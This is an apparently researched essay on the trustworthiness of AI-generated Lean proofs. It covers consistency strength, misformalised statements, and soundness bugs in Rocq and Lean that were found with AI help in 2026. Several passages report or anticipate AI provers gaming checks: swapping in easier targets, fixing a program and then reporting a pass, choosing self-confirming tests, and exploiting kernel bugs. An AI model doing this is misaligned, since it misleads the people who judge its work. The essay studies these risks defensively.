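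Logicians usually measure a logic's strength against ZFC, the standard axioms of set theory, from which almost all of mathematics can in principle be derived. Lean is somewhat stronger, and matching it requires adding strongly inaccessible cardinals to ZFC. A strongly inaccessible cardinal is an infinite size too large to reach from smaller sets, either by taking the set of all subsets of one or by combining fewer than that many of them. The sets below such a cardinal satisfy all the axioms of ZFC, so they form a mathematical universe of their own, and Lean's universes play a similar role.

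Benjamin Werner showed in 1997 how to build set theory inside a type theory like Lean's. Each set becomes a tree whose branches lead to its members, and with enough universes the trees satisfy ZFC with any chosen number of inaccessible cardinals. Carneiro's thesis does the reverse, interpreting Lean's types as sets and using inaccessible cardinals for the universes. A contradiction in either theory would therefore produce one in the other, which makes them equiconsistent. The set theory is ZFC with a separate axiom for each number *n*, saying that at least *n* inaccessible cardinals exist, though people usually describe it less exactly as ZFC plus infinitely many inaccessible cardinals. Any one Lean proof uses only finitely many universes, so it needs only finitely many of these axioms.

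A judge who distrusts the axiom of choice gains little by banning it. *CIC + EM ⊢ Con(ZF)* (2026) shows that the underlying type theory with excluded middle, but without choice, already proves that ZF (ZFC without choice) is consistent.

Isabelle is most often used with higher-order logic, together called Isabelle/HOL, which assumes much less. Paulson (2022), in *Is Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory the foundation of mathematics?*, notes that higher-order logic is equal in strength to a slightly restricted version of Zermelo's set theory, an older and weaker system than ZFC. Paulson thinks this might be enough for most ordinary mathematics, and cites the wide range of topics formalised in Isabelle/HOL and HOL Light. Users who need more can add ZFC as an extension, which Paulson (2026) provides in *Zermelo Fraenkel Set Theory in Higher-Order Logic*. Rabe and Iancu's *A Formalized Set-Theoretical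 Semantics of Isabelle/HOL* translates Isabelle/HOL into ZFC, which gives anyone who trusts ZFC a reason to trust the weaker logic.

A logic with weak axioms can still be inconsistent if its rules for definitions are too permissive. Isabelle/HOL lets users define the same constant differently for different types, and Kunčar and Popescu (2017), in *Comprehending Isabelle/HOL's consistency*, warn that combining this with definitions of new types can make the logic inconsistent. For example, suppose a type T consists of the truth values True and *c*, where *c* is defined as "T has more than one member". If *c* is true, then T has only one member, so *c* is false. If *c* is false, then T has two members, so *c* is true. A system that allows both kinds of definition has to detect such circular definitions.

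### What Gödel's theorem rules out

If Lean's logic is consistent, Lean cannot prove that it is. Kurt Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out such a proof in any consistent theory that includes basic arithmetic and whose axioms a program can list. The theorem also explains why ZFC, if consistent, cannot prove that an inaccessible cardinal exists. As *The Principles of Probability* (2025) points out, ZFC could then prove its own consistency.

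A proof in Lean that Lean's logic is consistent would give no reason to trust the logic, because an inconsistent theory proves everything, including its own consistency. If Lean's kernel accepted a theorem that really stated that Lean's logic is consistent, the judge should conclude that either the logic is inconsistent or the kernel has a bug.

Proofs of consistency are therefore always relative to another theory, usually a stronger one. For example, Reservoir's *New Foundations is consistent* describes a Lean project about New Foundations, an alternative set theory. Mathematicians already knew that New Foundations is consistent if and only if another theory is, and the project built a model of that other theory in Lean. The model should convince anyone who trusts Lean's logic that New Foundations is consistent. One could justify Lean's logic in turn by assuming a single infinite collection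 of inaccessible cardinals, but one would then have to trust that assumption, which is stronger than assuming *n* of them for each *n*.

The same limit applies to machine-checked proofs about kernels. According to Carneiro, Lean can in principle prove that a kernel follows Lean's rules, but it cannot prove anything that would imply the rules are unconditionally sound.

### When consistency is not enough

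A logic can be consistent and still prove false statements. *Reflections on Trusting Lean* (Bresolin and Mamino, 2026) gives the example of ZFC with the extra axiom "ZFC is inconsistent". If ZFC is consistent, then by Gödel's theorem it cannot prove its own consistency, so adding this axiom causes no contradiction. Yet the new theory proves that a derivation of a contradiction from ZFC exists, when none does. For any specific candidate, the theory can also prove that it is not such a derivation.

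Whether consistency is enough depends on the form of the claim. *Safety Is Π1, Provability Is Σ1* (Kang and Kim, 2026) explains the two simplest forms. A claim is Π1 if it means that every case passes a test that a program can carry out, and Σ1 if it means that at least one case does.

Fermat's Last Theorem is a Π1 statement. It says that no positive whole numbers *a*, *b*, *c* and *n*, with *n* at least 3, satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ*, and a program can test any given four numbers. If the theorem were false, some four numbers would satisfy the equation, and Lean's logic could prove that they do by carrying out the arithmetic. If the logic also proved the theorem, it would contradict itself. So if the logic is consistent and proves the theorem, the theorem is true. The same goes for the Riemann hypothesis, which is equivalent to an inequality that a program can test for one whole number at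 a time. For both results, the judge only has to believe that Lean's logic is free of contradictions.

Consistency is not enough to justify trusting a proof of the twin prime conjecture, which says that beyond every number there is a pair of primes that differ by 2. No calculation could refute the conjecture, because however far a search goes without finding another pair, there might still be one higher up. A consistent theory could therefore prove the conjecture even if it were false. To accept such a proof, the judge has to believe that the theory proves no false Σ1 statements, and ZFC with the extra axiom shows that consistency does not guarantee this.

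Bresolin and Mamino use the twin prime conjecture to ask what a Lean proof should mean to a mathematician who accepts ZFC and the inaccessible cardinals. They show that Lean's type theory and ZFC with the inaccessible cardinals prove exactly the same statements of second-order arithmetic, the language of whole numbers and sets of whole numbers. A mathematician who accepts these axioms can therefore believe the twin prime conjecture if Lean proves it. Equiconsistency alone would not justify that belief, because ZFC can also be equiconsistent with ZFC plus a false axiom.

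The proof has two directions.

1. Suppose the set theory proves a statement. Lean can build Werner's model of the set theory, in which the statement holds. Bresolin and Mamino show that the whole numbers inside the model correspond exactly to Lean's own, and likewise for sets of whole numbers. The statement therefore holds for Lean's numbers too. They have checked this direction in Lean.
2. Suppose Lean proves a statement. Carneiro's interpretation turns the Lean proof into a member of a certain set, and the set theory can show that this set has a member only if the statement is true.

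The step about matching numbers matters because Lean can also build models of set theory whose whole numbers include more than the ordinary 0, 1, 2 and so on. One of these models satisfies ZFC but contains an extra "number" that encodes a contradiction in ZFC.

Second-order arithmetic covers a lot of mathematics, since sets of whole numbers can encode real numbers and continuous functions. But it cannot express claims about all functions from real numbers to real numbers, so the result does not cover every theorem in Mathlib.

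### The logic compared with the program

A judge has much better reason to worry about the kernel's code than about the logic it implements. ZFC has been in use for about a century, and nobody has found a contradiction in it or in its extension by inaccessible cardinals. Kernels have a worse record. Carneiro reports no soundness bugs in any release of the Lean 3 kernel, but several appeared in Lean 4 when its developers extended the kernel to make it faster.

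Those extensions also make the logic that Lean 4 implements different from the one logicians have studied. Carneiro regards most of the new features as abbreviations, but nested inductive types and a rule that identifies a structure with the one rebuilt from its components change the theory enough that the 2019 proof no longer applies directly. Later work by Sebastian Ullrich covers some of the changes. Carneiro has also found an error in the thesis's proof that each expression has essentially only one type. He still believes that claim, and the consistency result can be proved without it. An undated talk abstract from the Isaac Newton Institute describes the theory behind Lean as "not well understood", even by specialists. If a prover did find a contradiction in Lean's rules, one of these newer features would be a more likely source than set theory.

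Running several kernels would not help in that case, because every kernel that correctly implemented the rules would accept the proof. A judge can instead ask for a proof that assumes less. If the theorem is provable in higher-order logic, the prover could supply an Isabelle/HOL version, which would still hold even if inaccessible cardinals turned out to be contradictory. Bresolin and Mamino's result also implies that a program could translate Lean proofs about arithmetic into set theory for a separate check, though they are unsure whether this would be practical. The Isaac Newton Institute's abstract mentions work on a tool to test whether a Lean proof can be replayed in ZFC alone.

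## Whether the formal statement says what was meant

Even with a sound logic and a correct kernel, the judge needs the first of the four premises, that the formal statement expresses what the judge means. A formal statement or definition that expresses something else is a misformalisation, and no kernel can detect one.

### A true theorem that misses its target

Here is a plausible attempt to state the twin prime conjecture in Lean, with a complete proof.

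```
theorem twin_primes : ∀ N : ℕ, ∃ p q : ℕ,
    N < p ∧ N < q ∧ p.Prime ∧ q.Prime ∧ p ≠ q ∧ p - q ≤ 2 := by
  intro N
  obtain ⟨p, hp, hp'⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (N + 1)
  obtain ⟨q, hq, hq'⟩ := Nat.exists_infinite_primes (p + 1)
  exact ⟨p, q, by omega, by omega, hp', hq', by omega, by omega⟩
```

The formal statement seems to mean that for every N there are two different primes above N that are at most 2 apart. All primes above 2 are odd, so such a pair would have to differ by exactly 2. This looks like a fair version of the twin prime conjecture.

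The mistake is in the subtraction. The natural numbers, ℕ, include no negative numbers, so Lean's subtraction on them stops at zero and 5 − 7 is 0. The proof takes any prime p above N and any larger prime q, so p − q is 0, which is at most 2. For N = 110, it could take 113 and 127, which are 14 apart. The theorem therefore amounts only to Euclid's result that there are infinitely many primes. The proof is valid and uses no unusual axioms, so even comparator would accept it if the judge had put this statement in the challenge file.

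Division causes similar trouble. Lean defines y/0 as 0 (Mejari, Piga and Forgione, 2026, *From Pen-and-Paper to Machine-Checked Proofs*), so a theorem about a ratio often needs an explicit hypothesis that the denominator is not zero. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with matrices. The textbook statement is that a nonempty set of matrices closed under products and inverses contains the identity matrix. Mathlib defines the inverse of a non-invertible matrix as the zero matrix. In Lean, the set containing only the zero matrix therefore meets both conditions but does not contain the identity, so the Lean version is false.

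A false formal statement is usually less dangerous than one that is too weak, because a false statement can't be proved. The Xena Project gives a version of Fermat's Last Theorem that doesn't exclude zero. Lean accepts it as well-formed, but 0³ + 0³ = 0³ refutes it, so no proof will compile. A statement that is too weak is easier to prove, and a prover rewarded for accepted proofs benefits from the mistake. The extreme case is a vacuous statement, in which nothing satisfies the hypotheses. *Lecture 6 — Auto-formalization of mathematics with Lean* warns that anything follows from such hypotheses. If the judge also accepts disproofs, false statements become dangerous too, because a prover could disprove the faulty version using zeros and be credited with refuting Fermat's Last Theorem.

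### What the judge has to read

The judge has to read the statement, the definition of every term in it, and the definitions behind those, down to ones the judge already trusts. The lemmas and the proof do not affect what the statement means. In the twin prime example, the judge would need to look up Lean's definitions of primes and subtraction, but could ignore `exists_infinite_primes` and the tactic `omega`.

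Some of a formal statement's meaning does not appear in its text. The Lean Language Reference advises particular care with custom notation and type classes, which Lean uses to decide, for example, which multiplication a symbol refers to. Zhang and colleagues found an error of this kind in Claude Opus 5.5's translation of a theorem that gives a formula for the number of essentially different commutative groups with *n* elements. The translation had to compare two group structures on the same *n* elements, but Lean silently used the elements' built-in multiplication for both. All structures then counted as the same, so the translated theorem meant that the formula always gives 1. The correct answer for *n* = 4 is 2.

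Reading only statements and definitions can save a lot of work. OpenAI's ten results from August come with a 249-page manuscript. According to noze, a file in the repository lists twelve main results with the name and location of each Lean statement, so a judge needs to read only those twelve statements and their definitions. One of them is Ehrhart's volume conjecture, that a convex body in *n* dimensions has volume at most (*n* + 1)ⁿ/*n*! if its centre of mass is at the origin and its interior contains no other point with whole-number coordinates. The written proof uses advanced complex analysis, but a judge needs only the notions in the statement to understand it.

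Quartz (2026) took the repository's `sorry` count of zero to mean that every step of the formal proofs was verified. The count does not show whether the twelve formal statements express what was meant. The repository listed them as "agent-reviewed", and noze notes that peer review had not begun.

The smooth Poincaré release in December similarly leaves a judge less to check, because the formal theorem is simply the negation of the conjecture. GeekRadar reports that the lead paper distinguishes its spheres with Khovanov homology, while the Lean proof counts objects called monopoles, but someone judging the formal statement can ignore both methods.

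Checking the statement takes the judge much more work when the library lacks the necessary definitions. At the time of the Xena Project's post, a proposed Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, another of the Millennium Prize Problems, relied on over 10,000 lines of code beyond Mathlib. The company Axiom announced that its AI had formalised the post's other example, the classification of finite simple groups. The file with the statement imports over 250,000 lines from Tau Ceti, an AI-generated library. About 5,600 of those lines contain the definitions that matter, including those of all the sporadic groups, the 26 exceptions that fit no general pattern. The judge can skip the other lines, but checking these requires a specialist, and the Xena Project knew of nobody who claimed to have checked the sporadic groups carefully.

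The Xena Project considers the proof itself by far the best evidence that this statement is correct. The classification says that every finite simple group is on a certain list. If a faulty definition left a group off the list, the theorem would be false, and Axiom's system could not have proved it. But the proof would not reveal a faulty definition that let extra groups onto the list, because a theorem saying only that the list is complete would still be true.

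### How often translations go wrong

Zhang and colleagues measured how often AI systems mistranslate statements into Lean. They took 227 statements from four university textbooks and asked each system for a formal statement without a proof. They accepted a translation if it compiled and GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Their main system was an agent built on GPT-5.2, which could search Mathlib and use Lean's error messages to repair its work. Three people then reviewed all 67 of the agent's translations that compiled but failed the models' review. For the other systems, two newer AI models reviewed the corresponding translations.

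| System | Compiled | Accepted | Compiled, rejected and confirmed wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, one attempt | 23.8% | 19.8% | 3.1% |
| GPT-5.2 agent | 87.2% | 57.7% | 23.8% |
| GPT-6 Astra, one attempt | 94.3% | 83.3% | 0.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5, one attempt | 96.0% | 83.3% | 1.3% |

More than a quarter of the agent's translations that compiled (54 of 198) were wrong according to most of the human reviewers. A few of the accepted ones were probably wrong too, since an expert who checked a sample of 70 rejected three.

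Lean's error messages led to many of these mistakes. When the researchers let GPT-5.2 run Lean but gave it no other tools, the number of translations that compiled rose from 54 to 203, and the number accepted rose from 45 to 127. But the number that compiled and failed the review also rose, from 9 to 76. A model that keeps editing a translation until it compiles can change what the translation means. In one of the agent's translations, a condition meant to restrict every loop in a region never referred to the loop, so it was always true. For the versions of the agent that could run Lean, the models accepted 82.9 per cent of translations that took one or two steps, but only 11.5 per cent of those that took 19 to 24. Harder statements presumably take more steps, which may explain part of the difference.

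*LeanSide* (2026), which presents a system that translates students' proofs into Lean one step at a time, reports the same tendency. Experts judged 22 of 117 incorrect steps to be unfaithfully translated, compared with 18 of 1,038 correct ones. In 12 cases, a student had made a small mistake that Lean would not accept even as a statement, such as multiplying matrices of incompatible sizes, and the system's repair loop fixed it despite instructions to preserve it. Translation was therefore less reliable for incorrect steps, where a judge most needs it to be faithful.

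The newest models in the table, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5, do far better. GPT-5.2, their only judge, rejected 54 of their translations, and the reviewers confirmed errors in only 4 of those. The real error rates may be higher, because nobody reviewed the translations that GPT-5.2 accepted, and Opus 5.5 helped to review its own work. The textbooks are also freely available online, so they may have been in both models' training data.

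Textbook statements are easier to translate than research that needs new definitions. *MathAtlas* (2026) notes that earlier work on faithfulness covered mostly competition and undergraduate problems and did not test definitions. For *MathAtlas*, people labeled 200 machine translations of graduate-level statements and definitions as aligned or misaligned with the originals. Researchers can use this set to test automatic reviewers on definitions, including kinds for which a judge might otherwise have to read thousands of lines.

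### Errors in published collections

Expert-curated collections also contain misformalisations. For *ReForm* (2025), two experts compared each formal statement with the original problem, and a third settled disagreements. In miniF2F, a widely used set of mostly school-level competition problems, they found formal statements that included the answer the original problem asked for, so a prover only has to confirm the answer rather than find it.

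Contributors to *Formal Conjectures* have fixed 291 misformalisations. This count includes only the mistakes that somebody found, so dividing it by the collection's current 7,559 statements would not give an error rate. At least 83 per cent of the 291 were mistakes in translating an informal statement that was accurate and explicit. In the other cases, the original left something unsaid or was itself wrong. For example, attempts to formalise Erdős Problem 978, a question about the values of polynomials, showed that the question needed several extra conditions.

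Formalisation can expose a similar gap in a textbook. Mejari and colleagues formalised a standard lemma about recovering a noise signal from measurements and found that, under the book's assumptions, it holds only with probability 1 ("almost surely"). They found a counterexample to the apparent claim that it holds for every possible run of the noise. A judge comparing the Lean version with the book would notice a difference, and the Lean version would be correct.

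### Checking a statement

The most direct precaution is for a person to write the challenge file before the prover starts. *Interactive theorem proving is not adversarially robust*, part of the LessWrong post "Lies, Damned Lies, and Proofs", makes the case for this. The post warns that people often misdefine a concept in a way that makes the proof trivial, and that a model may quietly replace a difficult target with an easier one. The post reports that an early version of Gemini, when asked to test a deliberately faulty sorting program, corrected the program first and then said it had passed. One commenter said they write their main theorem statements with as little AI help as possible, so that the statements contain only their own "(hopefully random) mistakes" and no adversarial manipulation.

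Random mistakes in a formal statement are still a problem with a strong prover, because it may find the easy proof that a mistake allows even if it isn't trying to cheat. Such mistakes are less likely if many people have examined the statement. If the statement was also written before the proof, nobody could have tailored it to the proof. *Formal Conjectures* contained statements of the Jacobian conjecture, about when polynomial maps can be reversed, and of the Hopf problem, about the six-dimensional sphere, before mathematicians announced solutions to either. Formal proofs of those statements later confirmed both results. OpenAI used the collection's Navier–Stokes statement with only technical changes.

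A trusted statement can also change meaning when the library it uses changes. In the benchmark *Lean Eval*, developers write each problem statement once and judge all submissions against it. The benchmark supports two versions of Lean, each with its own version of Mathlib. Automatic tests confirm that the statements compile in both versions, but don't check whether they mean the same thing in each.

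**Sanity lemmas** are small theorems that test whether a definition behaves as expected. For the twin prime statement, checking whether the condition rules out 113 and 127 would expose the faulty subtraction. *Formal Conjectures* has 2,144 such tests and 608 statements that develop the basic theory of new definitions. Together they make up 36 per cent of the collection. But a definition can pass every test and still be wrong in a case that nobody tried, and an AI that writes both the definition and its tests may choose tests that pass. A theorem that determines the object completely is more convincing. For example, all complete ordered fields have the same structure, so a construction of the real numbers is correct if it provably gives a complete ordered field. The judge then has to read only the definition of a complete ordered field.

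Provers can also test formal statements by trying to prove and disprove them. AlphaProof regularly does this with the entries in *Formal Conjectures*, and when people inspect the results, they mostly find misformalisations. An unexpectedly easy solution to a famous problem is therefore a reason to reread the statement. Sometimes the proof shows that a mistake was harmless. The formal version of Erdős Problem 124 had an unintended extra hypothesis, but the proof by the AI system Aristotle did not use it, so the intended theorem was also true.

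**Proving two formalisations equivalent** helps if different people or models wrote them independently. However, any two true statements are logically equivalent, so once someone has proved Fermat's Last Theorem, Lean can prove it equivalent to 2 + 2 = 4. Zhang and colleagues therefore required a proof in each direction and checked that each proof used the statement it started from. Their method confirmed 113 of 183 pairs of accepted translations as equivalent and left the other 70 undecided. Comparing definitions avoids this problem, because two definitions of "prime" agree only if they pick out the same numbers. With either comparison, two translators may still make the same mistake.

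**Translation back into prose** lets a judge who cannot read Lean compare two ordinary sentences, but the translator may restore the intended meaning. A model could easily describe the faulty twin prime statement as saying that the primes "differ by at most 2". *Faithful Autoformalization via Roundtrip Verification and Repair* (2026) adds a formal check, in which a model formalises the prose again and a solver tests whether the two formal versions are equivalent. In a trial on 25 traffic and wildlife rules, the solver's verdicts largely matched the faithfulness judgements of one of the paper's researchers. The researchers treat this result as a rough guide, and the rules were much simpler than research mathematics.

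**Review by other models** takes the least effort of these checks and works fairly well. Zhang and colleagues used a two-model test on a sample of 59 translations by Aristotle, and it agreed with the majority of human reviewers on 54 of them. The majority confirmed 44 of the test's 46 acceptances, but only 10 of its 13 rejections. The reviewers also disagreed with each other. They gave the faulty statement about matrices scores of 10, 5 and 2, so at least one of them missed the problem with the zero matrix.

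As translators improve, a larger share of a reviewer's objections will be false alarms. Suppose a model reviews 1,000 translations and misjudges 10 per cent of the good ones and 10 per cent of the bad ones. If 300 are bad, it rejects 270 of them along with 70 good ones, so most of its objections are justified. If only 10 are bad, it rejects 9 of them along with 99 good ones. A judge who then starts ignoring the objections will miss the few that are correct. Adding a second model gives only limited help, because different models tend to make the same mistakes.

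A reviewer also needs to see the text surrounding the original statement. *Aligning Faithfulness for Theory-Scale Autoformalization* (2026) includes test cases that give a reviewer the informal and formal statements without that text. In some of them, the formal statement is faithful under one version of the missing text and unfaithful under another. The correct response is then to say that the material does not settle the question, because any confident answer would be a guess.

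### The audit of OpenAI's ten results

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *A Human Audit of OpenAI's AI-Generated Mathematical Proofs*, collected 18 assessments covering all ten of the August results. They distinguished between the theorem that Lean checked, the theorem in the manuscript, and the achievement that OpenAI advertised. They found no confirmed error in any main result that had survived further scrutiny.

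This is encouraging, but the reviewers worked mostly on the written arguments. They recalculated constants, followed constructions and questioned how the manuscript used earlier results. Some looked at whether the formal statements matched the manuscript, but the audit does not report a systematic comparison of all twelve Lean statements. For a weak judge, that comparison matters most, and it requires far less reading than the proofs. Sienicki and Sienicki also helped write some of the assessments and used AI in preparing the article. They caution that 18 documents do not mean 18 independent reviewers.

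The chapter on Ehrhart's conjecture drew the most serious reservation. One reviewer asked for minor revisions, and another asked for major ones because several steps in the analysis were too compressed to check. Neither found an error. As with the Navier–Stokes paper, gaps in the prose are no reason to doubt the theorem, as long as the Lean statement matches the conjecture. A judge who wants to know whether the conjecture is true would therefore do better to examine the Lean statement than to wait for the revision.

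A separate proof can make the judge less dependent on one formal statement. Connes's rigidity conjecture says that a group of a certain kind can be recovered from an algebra built from it. OpenAI's formal theorem gives infinitely many different groups with the same algebra. Shuoxing Zhou, working independently of OpenAI but with help from one of its models, found two such groups, which is enough to refute the conjecture. The conjecture would therefore still be refuted if OpenAI's Lean statement contained a mistake, although the claim of infinitely many groups still depends on OpenAI's work.

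The audit also records a mistake by a reviewer. The chapter on quantum games, in which two players try to win many rounds at once, contains a condition on the probability of losing a round. The manuscript marks losing with a bar over a symbol. Software that extracted the text from the PDF dropped the bar, which turned losing into winning, and an early assessment reported an error in the proof. The objection was plausible for the altered formula, but the revised assessment withdrew it after a check of the typeset page. An AI that formalised a theorem from the same extracted text could make the same mistake, and the resulting statement might still compile.

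## Errors found in kernels

The third of the four premises, that the kernel accepts only what the logic proves, has failed in Rocq, Isabelle and Lean. A soundness bug is an error that lets a checker accept a proof of a false statement. For decades people found these bugs by hand. In 2026 AI models began to find them too, and they helped expose several in Lean within two months.

### The record before AI search

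Rocq, formerly called Coq, has a detailed public record of its errors. Its *critical-bugs.md* file lists 49 fixed bugs and 6 open ones in stable releases from version 8.0 to 8.20. The largest group, 19 of the fixed bugs, concerns the code that computes expressions to test definitional equality. One of these let a user identify True with False, because Rocq translated two different names into the same OCaml name. Another made every calculation with a library for large numbers wrong on 32-bit computers. Seven bugs concern universes. At least four are mistakes in handling the numbers that stand for variables, like the one that turned "for all y, x = y" into "for all y, y = y". The developers rate many bugs as unlikely to occur by chance, and some of the open ones require a plugin or a specially made file.

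Isabelle's logic is simpler than Rocq's, but Isabelle has had soundness bugs too. It accepted some of the circular definitions that Kunčar and Popescu studied until its developers extended the check. Another bug came from working on proofs in parallel. While one proof was stuck, other threads continued as though it would succeed, so Isabelle could wrongly report success. HOL Light's 400-line kernel leaves less room for errors, but it can't prevent faults in the software that runs it. Paulson, who created Isabelle, acknowledges its bugs in *Why is it all in the kernel?* (2026) and writes that for all he knows somebody will discover "a new and monstrous bug" tomorrow.

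Lean 4's kernel, unlike Lean 3's, had several known soundness bugs before 2026. Carneiro found one while trying to prove parts of a Lean kernel correct. A correctness proof must justify every step the program takes, so it can expose a missing check that no ordinary file would reveal.

### AI models join the search

By March 2026 a researcher working with Anthropic's Claude had found seven bugs in Rocq's kernel. Such searches uncover faults like one in Rocq's guard checker, the part of the kernel that checks that recursive functions terminate. The guard checker missed some recursive calls that a function makes indirectly, so it accepted definitions that lead to a contradiction. VulnCheck's *Rocq Prover before guard checker accepts fixpoint passed as a higher-order argument* credits Tristan Stérin and Jonathan Brossard with the discovery and lists every version before 9.2.0 as affected.

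The main faults in Lean became known between July and September. The table shows how they affected comparator, Lean4Lean and nanoda, a separate Lean kernel that Chris Bailey wrote in Rust.

| Lean release | Finder | Part at fault | Other checkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.32.1, 22 July | Patrick Hulin, with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | A check for stray variables | Comparator was unaffected |
| 4.32.2, 28 July | Ramana Kumar, with AI assistance | Nested inductive types | Nanoda did not share the fault, but an older version had another; Lean4Lean shared it |
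| 4.33, 10 August | Not named | Universe levels | Comparator was affected unless it also ran a checker such as nanoda |
| 4.34, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Cache for definitional equality | Nanoda caught both known exploits |
| 4.34, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Test for whether something is a proposition | Nanoda accepted the false proof; Lean4Lean probably lacks the fault |
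| 4.34, 14 September | Daniel Selsam, with OpenAI's internal models | Memory management | Kernels not built on Lean's runtime were unaffected |

The first July fault mattered little in practice. The kernel checked definitions and theorems for variables left over from an unfinished proof, but it skipped definitions whose contents other proofs cannot unfold. An attacker could exploit this only with a program running in the same process as the kernel. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.1* (2026) points out that such a program already has more direct ways to make Lean accept a bad proof.

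The second fault attracted far more attention because it was used to "disprove" the famous Collatz conjecture. The conjecture says that every positive whole number eventually reaches 1 if you repeatedly halve it when it is even, or triple it and add one when it is odd. Starting from 6, for example, this gives 3, 10, 5, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. Extensive testing has produced no counterexample. On 25 July Kumar published a Lean "disproof" produced with AI assistance. It contained no `sorry`, and both Lean's kernel and a week-old version of nanoda accepted it.

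Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, writes in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576* (2026) that Kiran Gopinathan reduced the file to a short proof of False and reported the fault on 28 July. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour later and released a corrected version the same day. Their accounts do not give a repair time for the other faults in the table.

The error was in how the kernel handled nested inductive types. The kernel converts such a type into a simpler auxiliary one before checking it, and the conversion dropped some arguments without checking them. Lean's front end does check these arguments, so an ordinary source file could not trigger the error, but a program that sent the bad definition directly to the kernel could. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.32.2* (2026) warned users that even comparator was not enough to protect against the error.

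Nanoda checked the arguments that Lean's kernel missed, but the older version had an unrelated bug. Jeremy Chen had publicly reported this bug, so a judge using a week-old version was relying on a program with a known flaw. Nanoda's current version no longer contained it. The bad expression in the Collatz file was in a place that Lean's kernel did not check and in a form that the older nanoda accepted. Kumar thinks the timing was a coincidence, though he can't rule out that the model had seen Chen's report. Breitner suggested that models strong enough to find the Lean bug had only just become available.

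The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.33.0* (2026) lists twelve changes to the kernel and related code in the August release. Two of the six soundness fixes were for the July faults, and only one of the four new faults could get past comparator. The kernel had failed to recognise some universe levels that can turn out to be 0, the level of propositions. Another fault was a clash between names that users choose and names that the kernel generates for nested types. The developers also made Lean's kernel compare a name in projections that it had not been checking. The older nanoda had failed to check the same kind of name, but the release notes describe the change to Lean as hardening, not a soundness fix.

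Rocq had another serious fault in August. The kernel could leave universe checking switched off after the rest of the system reported that it was on again. This allowed a proof of False with no added axioms, and `Print Assumptions` gave no warning. No fix existed on 24 August, when Vasilev (2026) opened the ticket *CVE-2026-72714 rocq* for the Linux distribution Fedora. Fedora released corrected packages about six weeks later.

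Lean's September release fixed the three faults that Selsam had reported. The Lean Language Reference's *Lean 4.34.0* (2026) explains that the first came from the kernel's cache of earlier results. The kernel's test for definitional equality misses some true equalities, so it may find that *a* = *b* and *b* = *c* but not that *a* = *c*. The cache, however, grouped together all expressions linked by successful tests, so the kernel might reject *a* = *c* and then accept it later, after comparing other expressions. Each equality in the cache was legitimate, but other parts of the kernel needed consistent answers. A specially made file could exploit the change to obtain a recursor whose type and computation rule disagreed, and from that a proof of False. The developers replaced the cache with one that stores only the pairs the kernel has actually compared.

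The second September fault was a wrong default. Lean treats any two proofs of the same proposition as equal, so the kernel must prevent users from extracting arbitrary data from a proof. Otherwise one proof could contain 0 and another 1, and their equality would imply that 0 equals 1. When the kernel could not determine whether something was a proposition, it defaulted to "no" instead of rejecting the expression, which bypassed the safeguard. Nanoda also accepted the resulting false proof. A copy of the faulty test elsewhere in Lean's kernel needed a separate repair.

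The third fault was in the runtime, the software that manages memory for programs written in Lean. The runtime counts a program's references to each object and reuses the object's memory when the count reaches zero. On a machine with at least 18 gigabytes of free memory, an attacker could push this count past its maximum and make the runtime discard an object that the kernel was still using. Lean4Lean also depends on this runtime, but Nanoda, which is written in Rust, does not. The September release also requires a recent version of GMP, the library for large-number arithmetic, because older versions have bugs that can make Lean's results unsound in rare cases.

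### Faults in the program and faults in the logic

De Moura calls the Collatz fault "an implementation bug, not a hole in Lean's meta-theory", and the evidence supports him. The kernel skipped a check that Lean's rules require, and the repair restored the check without changing the rules. The September faults (a badly designed cache, a wrong default and an overflowing counter) are also programming errors. None of these faults is evidence that the logic is inconsistent.

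The Collatz fault was in a part of Lean that has less theoretical support than the rest. De Moura notes that Lean4Lean's proof of consistency does not yet cover inductive types. He expects that extending the proof to them would have exposed the fault, because the version of the kernel under study also contained it. Until someone finishes that proof, confidence in the logic of nested inductive types rests on the theory's similarity to simpler systems and the absence of known contradictions.

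When the kernel accepted the Collatz file, a weak judge would have been equally misled whether the fault was a programming error or a hole in the logic. A better-written kernel can reject a proof that exploits a programming error, but every correct kernel would accept a proof that exploits a hole in the logic.

Lean's developers also stress that the July and September faults required deliberately constructed input. People who ran Lean only on their own honest work were therefore very unlikely to encounter them. The Lean Language Reference makes an exception for proofs from an untrusted source, and a judge overseeing a superhuman prover is in that situation. The prover can write programs that construct unusual definitions, and if the prover's developers reward accepted proofs, they also encourage any trick that gets an invalid proof accepted.

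In *Can you hear the shape of a Lean soundness bug*, a LessWrong post about a wager, one of the bettors, Max, expects developers to put ever more effort into training models on theorem proving, and expects those models to cheat in Lean as they have elsewhere. Max also finds it unclear whether OpenAI was looking for every soundness bug it reported. Lean's release notes attribute the three September faults to adversarial testing, which suggests a deliberate search. But if a model can find such a fault when people ask it to, another model might find one unprompted while training on millions of proofs.

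In March, de Moura claimed that the core had been free of bugs. If the core means the whole kernel, the claim was refuted in July. It is easier to defend if the core means only the basic rules for functions and their arguments, since nested types and projections are extensions and the memory fault lay beneath the kernel. But the August and September faults affected definitional equality, which is part of the ordinary rule for applying a function, and universe levels, which are in Carneiro's minimal grammar for Lean. The claim was a reasonable description of the bugs people had found by March, but a poor guide to what a more capable search would find.

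### Why so much is in the kernel

Paulson concludes from the Collatz episode that too much of Lean is in its kernel. He connects this to proof objects, the stored proofs that he already considered a waste of memory. He compares them to a spare car that a driver tows everywhere and that fails just when the first one does. One argument for storing proofs is that an independent program can check them, but Paulson replies that he knows of no case in which such a program caught a soundness error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed.

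Paulson makes a strong case for small kernels. He recalls that logicians traditionally assumed as little as possible and derived the rest, and the HOL systems and Isabelle treat inductive types this way. When a user defines one, a program outside the kernel constructs it from existing types and proves its induction principle by the ordinary rules. A bug in this program normally makes the construction fail. Lean's kernel instead accepts the definition as a new primitive after a series of checks, and one missing check can make the logic's guarantees worthless.

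Most of the Lean faults in the table could not have occurred in HOL Light's kernel, which has no inductive types, universe levels or cache for definitional equality.

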